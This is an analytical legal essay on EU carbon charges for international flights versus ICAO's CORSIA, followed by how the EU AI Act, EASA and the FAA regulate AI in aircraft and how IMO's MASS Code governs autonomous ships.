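ICAO's Assembly agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. Under the scheme, airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere and do not have to cut their own. The credits cover only the industry's emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level. Participation is voluntary until 2027, when it becomes compulsory for most states with large aviation industries. ICAO wrote the scheme into standards under the Chicago Convention in 2018, and EU governments used Article 38 to notify ICAO of differences between those standards and EU law.

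An airline would pay far more for the same flight's emissions under the EU scheme than under CORSIA. Brazzola puts EU allowances at €66–93 per tonne and CORSIA credits at about $10–22. If the EU scheme covered the whole San Francisco flight today, with free allowances abolished, the flight's 189 tonnes would cost roughly €12,500 to €17,600. Under CORSIA, if the industry's emissions were back at their 2019 level, the airline would have to offset the 15% above the baseline, or about 28 tonnes, at a cost of $280 to $620.

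CORSIA also covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions, according to Brazzola, and leaves out flights involving China, India, Brazil and Russia. But participation is growing. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) counted 134 participating states from 2027, up from 88 in 2021.

### The 2026 proposal

When the EU last renewed the exemption, in 2023, it required the Commission to report by July 2026 on whether CORSIA was in line with the Paris Agreement and covered at least 70% of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA fell short, Euronews (2026) reported, the EU would probably extend its own scheme to departing flights from January 2027. Lecca (2026) reported in *UN aviation agency urges EU not to expand ETS to international flights* that, before the result was known, ICAO wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on 15 May to argue against an extension.

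The Commission found that CORSIA had failed, but on 17 July it proposed much less than a full extension. The law firm Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) sets out the terms. Nothing would change in 2027 or 2028. From 2029 to 2032, the scheme would also cover flights leaving the EEA for airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, which includes Istanbul, Dubai and Riyadh but no airport in the United States. Flights to the poorest countries and small island states would stay exempt, as would flights to destinations that account for less than 15,000 tonnes a year. Most arriving flights would stay outside the scheme, so the airline would owe nothing for the San Francisco flight even if it landed in Paris.

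The Commission justified the radius by saying that passengers might otherwise avoid the charge by changing planes at nearby hubs outside Europe. That is a fair reason to include Istanbul and Dubai, but it does not fully explain why the radius ends where it does. De Briant (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission had limited the scheme's reach to avoid another backlash from Washington and Beijing. The campaign group Transport & Environment also thought the radius reduced the risk of retaliation.

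The Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If CORSIA proves ambitious and effective, the EU scheme should shrink back to flights within the EEA, according to another law firm's analysis, Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. If not, the scheme could be extended more widely.

On the day of the proposal, ICAO objected that the plan would undermine the only global measure and could charge airlines twice for the same emissions. The proposal partly answers the second objection, since according to the law firm Linklaters it includes a deduction where both schemes apply. Corry (2026) reported in *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* that Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, called at an ICAO conference in Montréal in November for CORSIA to remain the only scheme for international flights.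 By then, most of the objectors were states inside the radius.

Opposition inside the EU may matter more. On 8 December Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise draft without the aviation extension, according to 24 Orë's *Presidenca irlandeze e BE-së propozon heqjen e zgjerimit të tregut të karbonit* (2026). Ministers were due to settle their position that Friday and then negotiate with the European Parliament. The exemption for international flights expires on 31 December 2026, and Destination 2050, an aviation industry alliance, warned in June that the scheme would then widen automatically. Lawmakers could still fix this afterwards, as they did in 2013, because airlines don't hand over allowances for a year's flights until the following year.

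### Retreat or leverage

On one reading, the EU won in court but lost the wider dispute. Since 2013 no foreign government has had to accept a European charge on its long-haul flights. The 2026 proposal left out the two countries whose earlier threats had worked, but covered weaker states inside the radius. CORSIA costs airlines a negligible amount.

On the other reading, the charge worked by pushing ICAO to act. The Kyoto Protocol had left aviation emissions to ICAO in 1997, but ICAO had achieved little by the time airlines faced the charge. It then formed its high-level group within a year, promised in 2013 to develop a global measure and adopted one, CORSIA, in 2016. Even in its objection of July 2026, ICAO credited the EU with an "instrumental role" in building consensus for CORSIA. It is hard to prove what would have happened without the charge, since ICAO had been studying market-based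 measures for years and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added pressure, but the sequence fits this reading well.

The two readings are compatible. The EU's threat probably produced a global scheme, and its retreat helps explain why the scheme was weak, since governments that had already made the EU back down had no reason to offer much. The dispute also fits a pattern Alter and Meunier described, in which a rule is made in one forum to loosen the position in another. The EU's leverage came from the size of its market, and it lost that leverage once other countries with large markets threatened to use their own.

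### An AI law at the same airports

If the EU or another large market enforced a general AI law against foreign aircraft and ships whose software had not passed its tests, the legal basis would be the same as in 2011. The host can attach conditions to access because the aircraft is on its runway or the ship is in its port, even when those conditions concern events far away. The claim to jurisdiction is, if anything, stronger for software, since a faulty landing system endangers people at the airport itself. The EU's own AI Act, however, leaves aircraft and ship equipment largely to sector laws.

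The EU is not a party to the Chicago Convention or SOLAS. In *Intertanko* (2008), the European court refused to test EU law against IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships and held that shipowners could not invoke the law of the sea convention. Foreign operators would therefore have trouble overturning an EU law on AI in the EU's courts, but other governments could still bring complaints against member states. They could also forbid their companies to comply, as they did before. The United States and China, which did most to stop the carbon charge, would have their own AI developers to protect.

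In a dispute over EU AI rules, opponents could not argue that a treaty assigns the subject to ICAO or IMO, as the Kyoto Protocol assigned aviation emissions to ICAO. They would have a better argument, because the Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates. ICAO issued no carbon certificate that the EU could have been accused of ignoring. For France or Germany, banning an aircraft with a valid airworthiness certificate would therefore come much closer to a strict treaty conflict than the carbon charge did.

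Compromise would also be harder over flight software than over carbon charges. Governments can easily reduce a charge. The EU cut its own back to flights within Europe in 2013, the Commission's 2026 proposal would stop it at 5,000 km and deduct what airlines pay under CORSIA, and since 2024 the EU has charged ships for only half the emissions of voyages between European and foreign ports. An airline can pay a charge without changing its aircraft, but if a regulator demands that flight software be redesigned or opened up, usually only the manufacturer can do it. If two regulators make incompatible demands on the same software, meeting one cannot count towards meeting the other. And if the EU exempted American and Chinese aircraft to avoid retaliation, as it did with carbon, aircraft with untested software would still land at European airports.

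## AI in aircraft: ICAO, the EU AI Act and EASA

When EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024, they kept aviation out of most of it and told the EU's aviation rule-makers to take its requirements into account in their own rules. Within Europe, this prevents a conflict between the general AI law and the aviation regime. The treatment of aircraft approved by other countries when they land in Europe still depends on the Chicago Convention. The EU has not tried to enforce the AI Act at airports in the way it once enforced the carbon charge.

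### The two lists in Annex I

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product regulated by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

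Annex I contains two lists (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*, online edition of the amended Act). Section A covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Makers of AI for these products must satisfy both the product law and the Act. Section B covers cars, trains, marine equipment, airport security and civil aviation, where the Act has far less effect.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Most of Articles 102 to 112 amend other laws. Article 60a, which the EU added in 2026, lets a government allow developers to test such AI in real conditions, provided the government first adopts a framework for the tests and notifies the European Commission. Three more articles, on supervised test schemes called sandboxes, apply only once lawmakers have written the high-risk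 requirements into the relevant product law. A drone maker therefore has no direct duty to meet Articles 8 to 15.

Article 2(2) functions as a conflict clause. Without it, a manufacturer's lawyers could have argued over whether aviation law or AI law was more specific, the same question that *lex specialis* fails to settle between treaties.

### Crewed aircraft and drones

Section B's entry for civil aviation refers to the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, but only "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and their engines, propellers, parts and remote controls. Read literally, it covers drones but not airliners. One likely reason is that small drones are sold in Europe with conformity marks, as toys are, whereas a public authority certifies an airliner's design.

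Some lawyers read the Act more broadly. *Why Are Product Conformity Regimes Relevant to High-Risk AI Systems*, a guide for the aerospace industry by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, predicts that the Act will treat many AI systems as high-risk because they form part of aircraft that need type certification (approval of the design). This reading would cover airliners as well as drones. The literal reading is more convincing, because the broader one would make the words about unmanned aircraft redundant.

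The choice between the two readings has limited effect. On either reading, Articles 8 to 15 do not apply directly to an airliner's software. Article 108, which carries the Act's requirements into aviation law, refers to AI systems that are "safety components" and does not use the term "high-risk". The definition of "safety component" has no exception for crewed aircraft. One odd result of the literal reading is that governments could use Article 60a to allow real-world tests of AI in drones but not in airliners.

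### How strong the duty is

The Commission fills in EU aviation law through delegated and implementing acts, which are detailed regulations it adopts under powers in the main law. Under Article 108 of the AI Act, when the Commission adopts such acts on AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) "shall be taken into account" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). The article inserted this duty into the provisions on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

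In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the Commission's duty to consider the AI Act's high-risk requirements to seven more provisions of EU aviation law, on subjects including crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Lawmakers described this as a technical correction. Under the same law, Article 108 applies from 27 July 2026, but Articles 8 to 15, which contain the requirements, will not apply to Section A products such as lifts until 2 August 2028. The Commission must therefore consider the requirements in aviation two years before lift makers have to meet them.

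The duty looks weak compared with the one the same law created for machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. For machines, the Commission must adopt new AI requirements that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, give a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation duty has no deadline, sets no level of protection, and arises only if the Commission decides to adopt an act on AI, so the Commission would not breach it by never adopting one.

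Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight. If the Commission adopted an airworthiness regulation that let software take over a landing with no way for the pilots to override it, the Commission could probably defend the regulation in court by showing that it had considered Article 14 and had aviation reasons for departing from it. A machinery regulation with the same gap would be much easier to challenge, because the Commission would have to show that the protection was still consistent with the Act.

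The machinery duty also covers quality management, record-keeping by the manufacturer, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, all of which the aviation duty leaves out. EU aviation law already requires airlines and manufacturers to report safety occurrences, and the sector has long experience of investigating them, which makes the omission less worrying.

In the preamble to the 2026 law, lawmakers predicted that Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which is more than the binding text requires. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties of its own. Another passage says that the Commission should act on the basis of aviation's technical features, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and enforcement. On paper, the aviation regime therefore prevails in Europe, and the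 general AI law lists subjects that aviation rule-makers must consider.

### Safety components

The scope of the duty depends on what counts as a safety component. Under the 2026 law, as before, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers health, safety or property. But the law narrowed the first criterion, so a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble leaves the provider to determine that purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation, convenience or performance optimisation.

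A manufacturer could try to use this to describe a runway-spotting camera system as mere pilot assistance. Article 6(1b) largely prevents that, because any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever the manufacturer calls it. If the camera system marked a taxiway as the runway, the aircraft could hit another aircraft.

Software on the ground raises harder cases. An airline might buy a program that predicts when parts will wear out, to save money on maintenance. If engineers still inspect every part on the usual schedule, a wrong prediction costs only money. If the airline skips inspections because the program predicts no wear, the same error could cause a crash. The danger therefore depends on how much people rely on the component, although the definition concerns the component itself.

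The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU and drafts its aviation rules, proposed a better way of sorting such tools in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). Under this proposal, a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on the output without that check should have the tool approved to a level that matches the risk.

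### EASA's proposal

EASA began turning the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules before Article 108 took effect. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divided the work into a general framework for AI, guidance on how to comply with it, and changes to the rules for each part of aviation. The list of rules to change has 17 entries, including airworthiness, air operations and aircrew, so the plan went beyond drones. EASA also planned to cover aerodromes, which Article 108 had left out, before the 2026 law brought them under the same duty.

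The agency published the framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The group that helped to develop it included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale.

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) sorts AI into levels by how authority is split between the software and the person using it. The landing examples below are illustrations.

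| Level | What the AI does | Example from a landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Catalogues video of past landings |
| 1 | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide | Marks the runway on the pilots' display |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilots supervise |
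| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands the aircraft without a pilot on board |

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explained that a person can override the software at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. He also said that EASA expected no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and put Level 3B at 2050. EASA is already preparing for Level 3. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on new guidance for operations in which the human is remote or absent, and for techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

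The safety effect of a failure also determines how much evidence a manufacturer must provide. EASA told Halldale that it was initially limiting how critical an AI system's function may be, and that it would not permit AI in certified environments to keep learning in service. Developers must train an updated model offline and introduce it through a controlled change process.

The limit on criticality has a good statistical justification. Under certification guidance in Europe and the United States, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate this, because after *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, which a fleet of 1,000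 airliners each flying 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years to accumulate.

Engineers have solved this for ordinary software largely by controlling how people write it. They break each aircraft requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular lines of code, then check every link between them. They can't trace requirements this way in a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no particular line of code recognises a runway.

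### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of controls on how developers collect data, train a model and test it. For a camera system that finds the runway, the developer first describes the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, including the kinds of runway, distances, approach angles, light, rain and snow. The developer then shows that the data represent those conditions, so if the domain includes snow-covered runways at dusk, the images must include them too.

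The developer must also keep the training data separate from the final test data. Otherwise a network could pass by memorising the airports in its training set and then fail at a new one. Further tests check whether small disturbances, such as glare or a dirty lens, change the result. Once the system is in service, the organisation that uses it must watch for declining performance and for conditions outside the declared domain. Pilots need enough explanation of its output to know when to stop trusting it.

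EASA leaves much of the method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), an engineering study, noted that developers had no further guidance on how to define the operational domain, and a 2026 version added that EASA does not specify which tools or processes to use. This gives engineers room to improve their methods. But two developers could describe the same airport approach very differently and both believe they had complied, so much depends on who reviews the evidence.

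The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a more basic objection. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers systems unsuitable for the cockpit if nobody can follow their reasoning. On that view, EASA should not be preparing approvals for Levels 2 and 3. EASA agrees that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, but treats this as a reason to design the human role more carefully.

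The framework's legal force depends on a second proposal (NPA), which EASA told Halldale would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations, as the AI Act requires. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that it was due in 2026. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work for Asia-Pacific regulators included the first proposal and the new guidance but no second proposal. Until EASA completes that step and the Commission amends the regulations, the framework gives manufacturers a good idea of what EASA will ask for but does not bind them.

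### The FAA and the joint standard

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so no general AI law sets out what the FAA must consider. In a 2024 roadmap, the agency chose to work within existing aviation rules, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it could. Like EASA's proposal, the roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which a developer trains and then freezes before approval, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

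If a design has a new feature that the FAA's airworthiness rules do not adequately cover, the agency can write special conditions for that design. This lets it approve a machine-learning system without waiting for a general rule. But each set of conditions applies to one project, so other regulators have no published code to compare with their own, only a series of individual decisions.

A private standard is the two agencies' best chance of staying aligned. In 2019, SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, formed a joint working group to write a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The resulting document has the same text at both bodies but is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller,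 lists the group among the bodies EASA works with.

The main standard for conventional aircraft software is already published as a single text under an American and a European number. Both agencies accept it as a way of showing compliance, so a manufacturer can prepare much of its evidence once. If the agencies accept the joint AI standard in the same way, it would do more to harmonise their rules than any treaty now does, even though no state has ratified it.

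Some differences would remain because the AI Act covers more than safety. Waller's presentation linked EASA's ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The objectives include avoiding unfair bias, protecting personal data and considering the risk that staff will lose their skills. The FAA has no similar mandate from a general AI law. A manufacturer might have to check for bias in a tool that grades trainee pilots before selling it in Europe, even if the FAA had asked only whether the tool was accurate.

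### A US-approved airliner in Paris

Suppose a US airline flies a US-registered airliner from New York to Paris. The aircraft has a machine-learning landing aid that finds the runway in camera images and guides the autopilot towards it. The FAA has approved the aid under special conditions, but EASA has never examined it.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, do not apply because the aircraft is crewed, and Article 2(2) would exclude them in any case. EASA's future AI specifications would not apply to its design either. Under the EU aviation regulation, EU design rules cover aircraft that are registered in a member state or that a European airline operates under a foreign registration, and this aircraft fits neither category.

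EU law has a general rule for foreign aircraft. They must comply with the applicable ICAO standards and, where ICAO has none, with the EU's own essential safety requirements, provided that these do not conflict with other countries' rights under international conventions. Because ICAO has no standard for learned software, the EU could try to apply its own requirements to the landing aid. Whether it may do so would depend on the rights the United States has under the Chicago Convention.

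Article 33 of the convention requires every state to recognise an airworthiness certificate from the state of registration if the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO sets. France must therefore recognise the FAA's certificate for a US-registered aircraft if the FAA's requirements meet that minimum, even if they do not match EASA's.

ICAO has no specific minimum standard for learned software, so the United States would say that France has to accept the FAA's certificate. France could reply that ICAO's general airworthiness standards, in Annex 8 to the convention, cover every system on the aircraft, and that the FAA's conditions for the landing aid are too lenient to meet them. This argument is reasonable but would be hard to win, because Annex 8 sets its standards in broad terms and expects each state to supply the detail from its own code or another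 state's. France would have to prove that the FAA's conditions fell below a very general minimum.

A US court has read Article 33 much as the United States would in this case, though it was ruling against the US government. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, the FAA grounded American DC-10s and barred foreign-registered ones from US airspace. It kept the ban on foreign aircraft even after European authorities had cleared their own. British Caledonian Airways and other carriers sued, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that this ban had violated Article 33. The court said the United States had to respect the judgement of the state of registration unless that state's requirements fell below ICAO's minimum. The ruling does not bind France, but the United States could cite it as fairly strong support.

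Regulators sometimes suspend flights without waiting for such arguments to be settled. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe on 12 March 2019, including those by foreign airlines, although the aircraft was still certified in the US. The FAA grounded it a day later. The 737 MAX software did not use machine learning, but regulators would probably respond the same way if it had, because few governments would insist on recognition of an aircraft's certification after a fatal crash.

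Before a crash, France has much weaker grounds for acting. The convention allows a state to prohibit flights temporarily for public safety, regardless of nationality, but a ban is hard to justify when nobody has collected the evidence for it. France would do better to accept the certificate and restrict how crews use the aid. For example, it could require all aircraft landing in low visibility to use conventional radio guidance. Rules on operating in French airspace apply equally to every airline, and the convention gives states far more freedom over such rules than over certificates.

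Recognition does not extend to European airlines that buy the same aircraft. If Air France ordered one, EASA would have to approve the design. A 2008 safety agreement between the EU and the United States lets EASA rely on much of the FAA's work and concentrate on matters such as new or unusual features. A machine-learning landing aid would surely count as one. EASA might then demand more training data, or refuse to let the aid control the autopilot. Two otherwise identical airliners could therefore land in Paris under different rules, the Air France one with the restriction and the foreign one without it.

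EU law does not require France to refuse the American aircraft, so there is strictly no treaty conflict. But the international rules have a gap, and Article 33 fills it in favour of whichever regulator approved the software first. The less ICAO prescribes, the more foreign approvals France has to recognise. This is safe only while every major regulator is careful. A country that wanted to attract aircraft registrations could offer an easier approval for AI and rely on Article 33 to have it recognised abroad.

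ICAO could change this by adopting a standard for learned software, which would give France a specific minimum to enforce. Such a standard seems unlikely soon, because regulators first need to agree on common questions, terminology and expectations about evidence. When EASA presented its approach in September 2026, it proposed that Asia-Pacific regulators develop these, and said it was not suggesting they copy one model unchanged.

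If ICAO adopted a standard, the United States could notify a difference under Article 38 and keep its own rules at home. But France would not have to recognise certificates issued under rules below the new minimum, so American manufacturers would have a strong reason to meet it. The standard would still take years to have much effect, because Article 41 exempts designs already in preparation.

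## Autonomous ships: the MASS Code and the law of the sea

ICAO has no standard for learned software, but IMO has a code for autonomous ships. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026, about six weeks after IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it. The code is voluntary, and nearly all of its provisions use "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments can test it while IMO works towards a binding version under SOLAS.

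The code applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) puts the lower size limit at 500 gross tonnage. The code excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. A ship counts as autonomous if software or people ashore take over or supplement work that crew on board would otherwise do, even if some or all of the crew remain. If a fully crewed tanker let software steer at night, the code could apply only to the steering.

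### The code's rank among other rules

Several provisions of the MASS Code serve as a conflict clause. Section 1.2.1 makes the code supplementary to other instruments and limits it to matters that those instruments do not cover adequately or fully. The preamble requires the code, and any use of autonomous ships, to conform to international law, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Under section 2.1, the code applies only where the flag State's maritime authority considers compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient".

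These provisions place the code below every treaty it overlaps with, so on paper it cannot conflict with any of them. Section 2.1 is the weak point, because the flag State alone decides whether SOLAS is impracticable or insufficient for its ship, and the code contains no test for either word. A registry competing for shipowners could abuse this by finding an expensive SOLAS rule impracticable and accepting a cheaper alternative, or by finding SOLAS sufficient and exempting the owner from the code.

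A voluntary code cannot release a state from a treaty, so any permission to depart from SOLAS must come from SOLAS itself. The convention lets a flag State accept arrangements at least as effective as the required ones, and exempt ships with novel features from some chapters. Under section 5.1.6 of the code, the flag State must note such exemptions and equivalents on the ship's SOLAS certificates. The 1972 convention on the collision regulations (COLREG), which contains the rules of the road at sea, allows much less flexibility. A flag State may adjust the lights, shapes and sound signals of an unusual ship, but no clause lets it waive the rules on keeping a lookout or giving way.

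### The regulatory gap analysis

Anyone seeking approval for an autonomous ship must compare it with the existing rules. The applicant first drafts a "concept of operations", which describes what the ship will do and which tasks software will perform. The code's model for this document has a section for all applicable rules, including national and local ones where the ship will sail. The applicant then submits a "regulatory gap analysis", which documents deviations from the rules and uses the risk assessment to justify each alternative as equivalent. Under section 5.1.3, the approved analysis accompanies the ship's safety certificate as a table that pairs each affected rule with the deviation or alternative. For a ship without a bridge, one row might pair the SOLAS rule on how much of the sea an officer must be able to see from the bridge with the cameras that give a remote operator the same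 view.

Port inspectors can read this table, which shows some of the flag State's choices under section 2.1. But it lists only deviations, so if SOLAS and a coastal State's pilotage law both apply and the ship complies with both, neither needs a row. Such overlaps should appear in the concept of operations, whose model form is optional. Each flag State approves its own tables, so two governments could approve identical ships with different lists. The code does not require them to send the lists to IMO, although comparing them would show where governments disagree about what SOLAS permits.

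### A master on shore

Under section 8.7.3, every autonomous ship should have a human master who can intervene when necessary. Chapter 14 allows the master to work on the ship or from a remote operations centre, a place ashore from which people run some or all of the ship's functions. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage as long as only one is responsible at a time, so a centre in Norway could hand a ship to one in Singapore mid-ocean. The incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

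Governments did not easily agree that the master of an autonomous ship could work ashore. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records that the group had already accepted this, if the technology allowed it, but one delegation still held that the master's overriding authority implied being on board. The group added that a master can delegate tasks but not the overriding responsibility.

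Each ship may have only one master at a time, but the code does not stop a master from commanding several ships. It clearly allows for centres that run more than one ship, since it provides for a joint staffing plan and for alerts that operators can sort by ship and pass to a colleague. Under section 6.4.2, the flag State may have to review its approval if operators it cleared for one ship take on a second. Each flag State decides how many ships are too many.

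Under section 16.5, people should be able to override the navigation system immediately, by simple means that work independently of it. How much this helps depends on the time available. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close a gap of six nautical miles in 12 minutes. If the software raises an alarm at that distance, a remote master who has been busy with another ship can probably still study the situation and act. If it detects the problem only at two miles, the master has four minutes to work out where the ship is, what is around it and why the software is unsure.

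An override from shore also needs a working connection. The code requires communications to keep working after any single failure. If the link drops anyway, the ship should enter a "fallback state" that the flag State has approved in advance, such as holding position or anchoring. Until the link returns, nobody controls a crewless ship. Stopping may be harmless in open water but dangerous in a crowded strait, so the code provides for more than one fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need for it.

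### Principles for software

Chapter 10 contains eight principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and prevention of unintended bias. They apply to all software, and the chapter has no separate rules for machine learning, even though IMO announced the code as a way to integrate "AI-enabled" ships. Most of the principles overlap with Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act without conflicting with them, so a developer could use much of the same evidence for both.

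The chapter is far less specific than EASA's learning assurance for aircraft. Both require a developer to define the conditions in which the software will work. But the code has nothing on keeping test data separate from training data, and it does not bar software that keeps learning in service. Section 9.5 requires systems to be able to "adapt to changing environments". Software updates that may affect a system's stability can trigger a new survey, but this safeguard would be hard to apply to a model that changes every day.

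The explainability principle covers "all decision-making processes". Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network recognises a fishing boat in a camera image, so a strict flag State could reject such a system, while a lenient one could accept a short manual as explanation. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, suggests a sensible middle course in which operators would need enough explanation to judge whether an output is reliable in the conditions the developer declared, but would not need to reconstruct each computation.

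For details, the MASS Code refers to engineering standards, most of which predate the current generation of AI. One of them, IEC 61508, is the main international standard for safety-related electronics. It advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety level above the lowest.

Flag States apply these principles to one ship at a time. Section 7.9 addresses events that could disable several systems on the same ship, but no provision addresses a faulty update that reaches a hundred ships under ten flags on the same day. Such a common-cause failure in tankers and gas carriers is one of the likelier ways ship software could cause a catastrophe.

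### Lookout, watchkeeping and rescue

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag State to exercise effective control over its ships and to ensure that each "is in the charge of a master and officers" with appropriate qualifications. Neves da Luz argues that the article requires the flag State's arrangement to produce qualified and effective control, and does not make the bridge the legal source of command. This reading fits the wording. Article 94 also requires a crew suited in number to the ship's type and equipment, and a flag State could argue that the right number for some designs is zero. The article obliges flag States to follow "generally accepted" international rules. The MASS Code does not have that status because it is voluntary and only a few months old, and Neves da Luz is careful not to overstate its role here.

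The lookout rule is harder to reconcile with a crewless ship. Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions. The rule applies to the vessel and does not mention a person, so a shipowner could argue that cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing. An opponent would answer that the rule separates sight and hearing from other means, such as radar, and that this distinction disappears if instruments can do both. The case for compliance is fairly good if a remote operator watches live video and listens to the ship's microphones, but much weaker if the ship relies on software with nobody watching.

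The MASS Code requires autonomous ships to comply with COLREG and their navigation systems to maintain "adequate situational awareness", but it has no provision on whether sensors alone satisfy Rule 5. A court will probably decide that question after a collision.

The IMO's training convention, STCW, applies to seafarers "serving on board", which on an ordinary reading excludes someone in an office. Its watchkeeping rules require the officer on navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in "a directly associated location", such as the chartroom. Section 14.1.3 of the MASS Code allows a flag State to treat a remote operations centre as such a location, even one on another continent.

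IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records one delegation's objection that governments had too little experience to decide this. The committee's working group kept the provision. However, the code cannot amend STCW, and it is weak evidence of a "subsequent agreement" on what the convention means, because it only permits the reading and one government disputed it. A port inspector could reasonably conclude that an office 5,000 km from the ship is not associated with its bridge. The flag State can avoid breaching STCW by putting an officer on the bridge, so this is not a treaty conflict in Jenks's strict sense, but doing so removes much of the benefit of operating the ship remotely.

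Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges flag States to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. In 2025 the committee decided that crewless ships should also be able to help people in danger, according to the classification society DNV, as reported by the shipping news site Marine Link. Chapter 21 of the code therefore requires a rescue plan for each ship, equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place for survivors to stay, with a way to talk to the centre ashore.

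A master's duty to go to a rescue extends only to what "may reasonably be expected" of the master. A well-designed crewless ship might be able to lower a net or a cradle, but it could not send sailors to lift out an unconscious swimmer. As such ships become more common on a route, the nearest vessel to a sinking yacht is more likely to be one that is legally required to do little.

### Friedman's and Neves da Luz's objections

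Neves da Luz argues that the danger with autonomous ships is a capability gap, in which a master is formally in command but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act. Neves da Luz rejects the common worry about a "responsibility gap", since the code always names a responsible human. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, is more concerned with whether the code fits the concepts of the law of the sea. Friedman had to work from a draft, and some of the objections look different against the final text.

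Friedman found a contradiction between the definition of autonomy, which excludes human intervention, and the requirement for human oversight. In the adopted code, "autonomous" describes equipment that determines its own actions "under specified conditions", and a person supervises it, much as an officer supervises an autopilot. Friedman also understood the code to require a minimum crew on board. But section 14.2.1.5 lets the flag State decide whether people on board or ashore fill each post, so the number on board can be zero. Some tension remains because section 8.7.2 requires operators always to be ready to take over from autonomous functions. Owners may therefore still need many operators ashore, which would reduce their labour savings.

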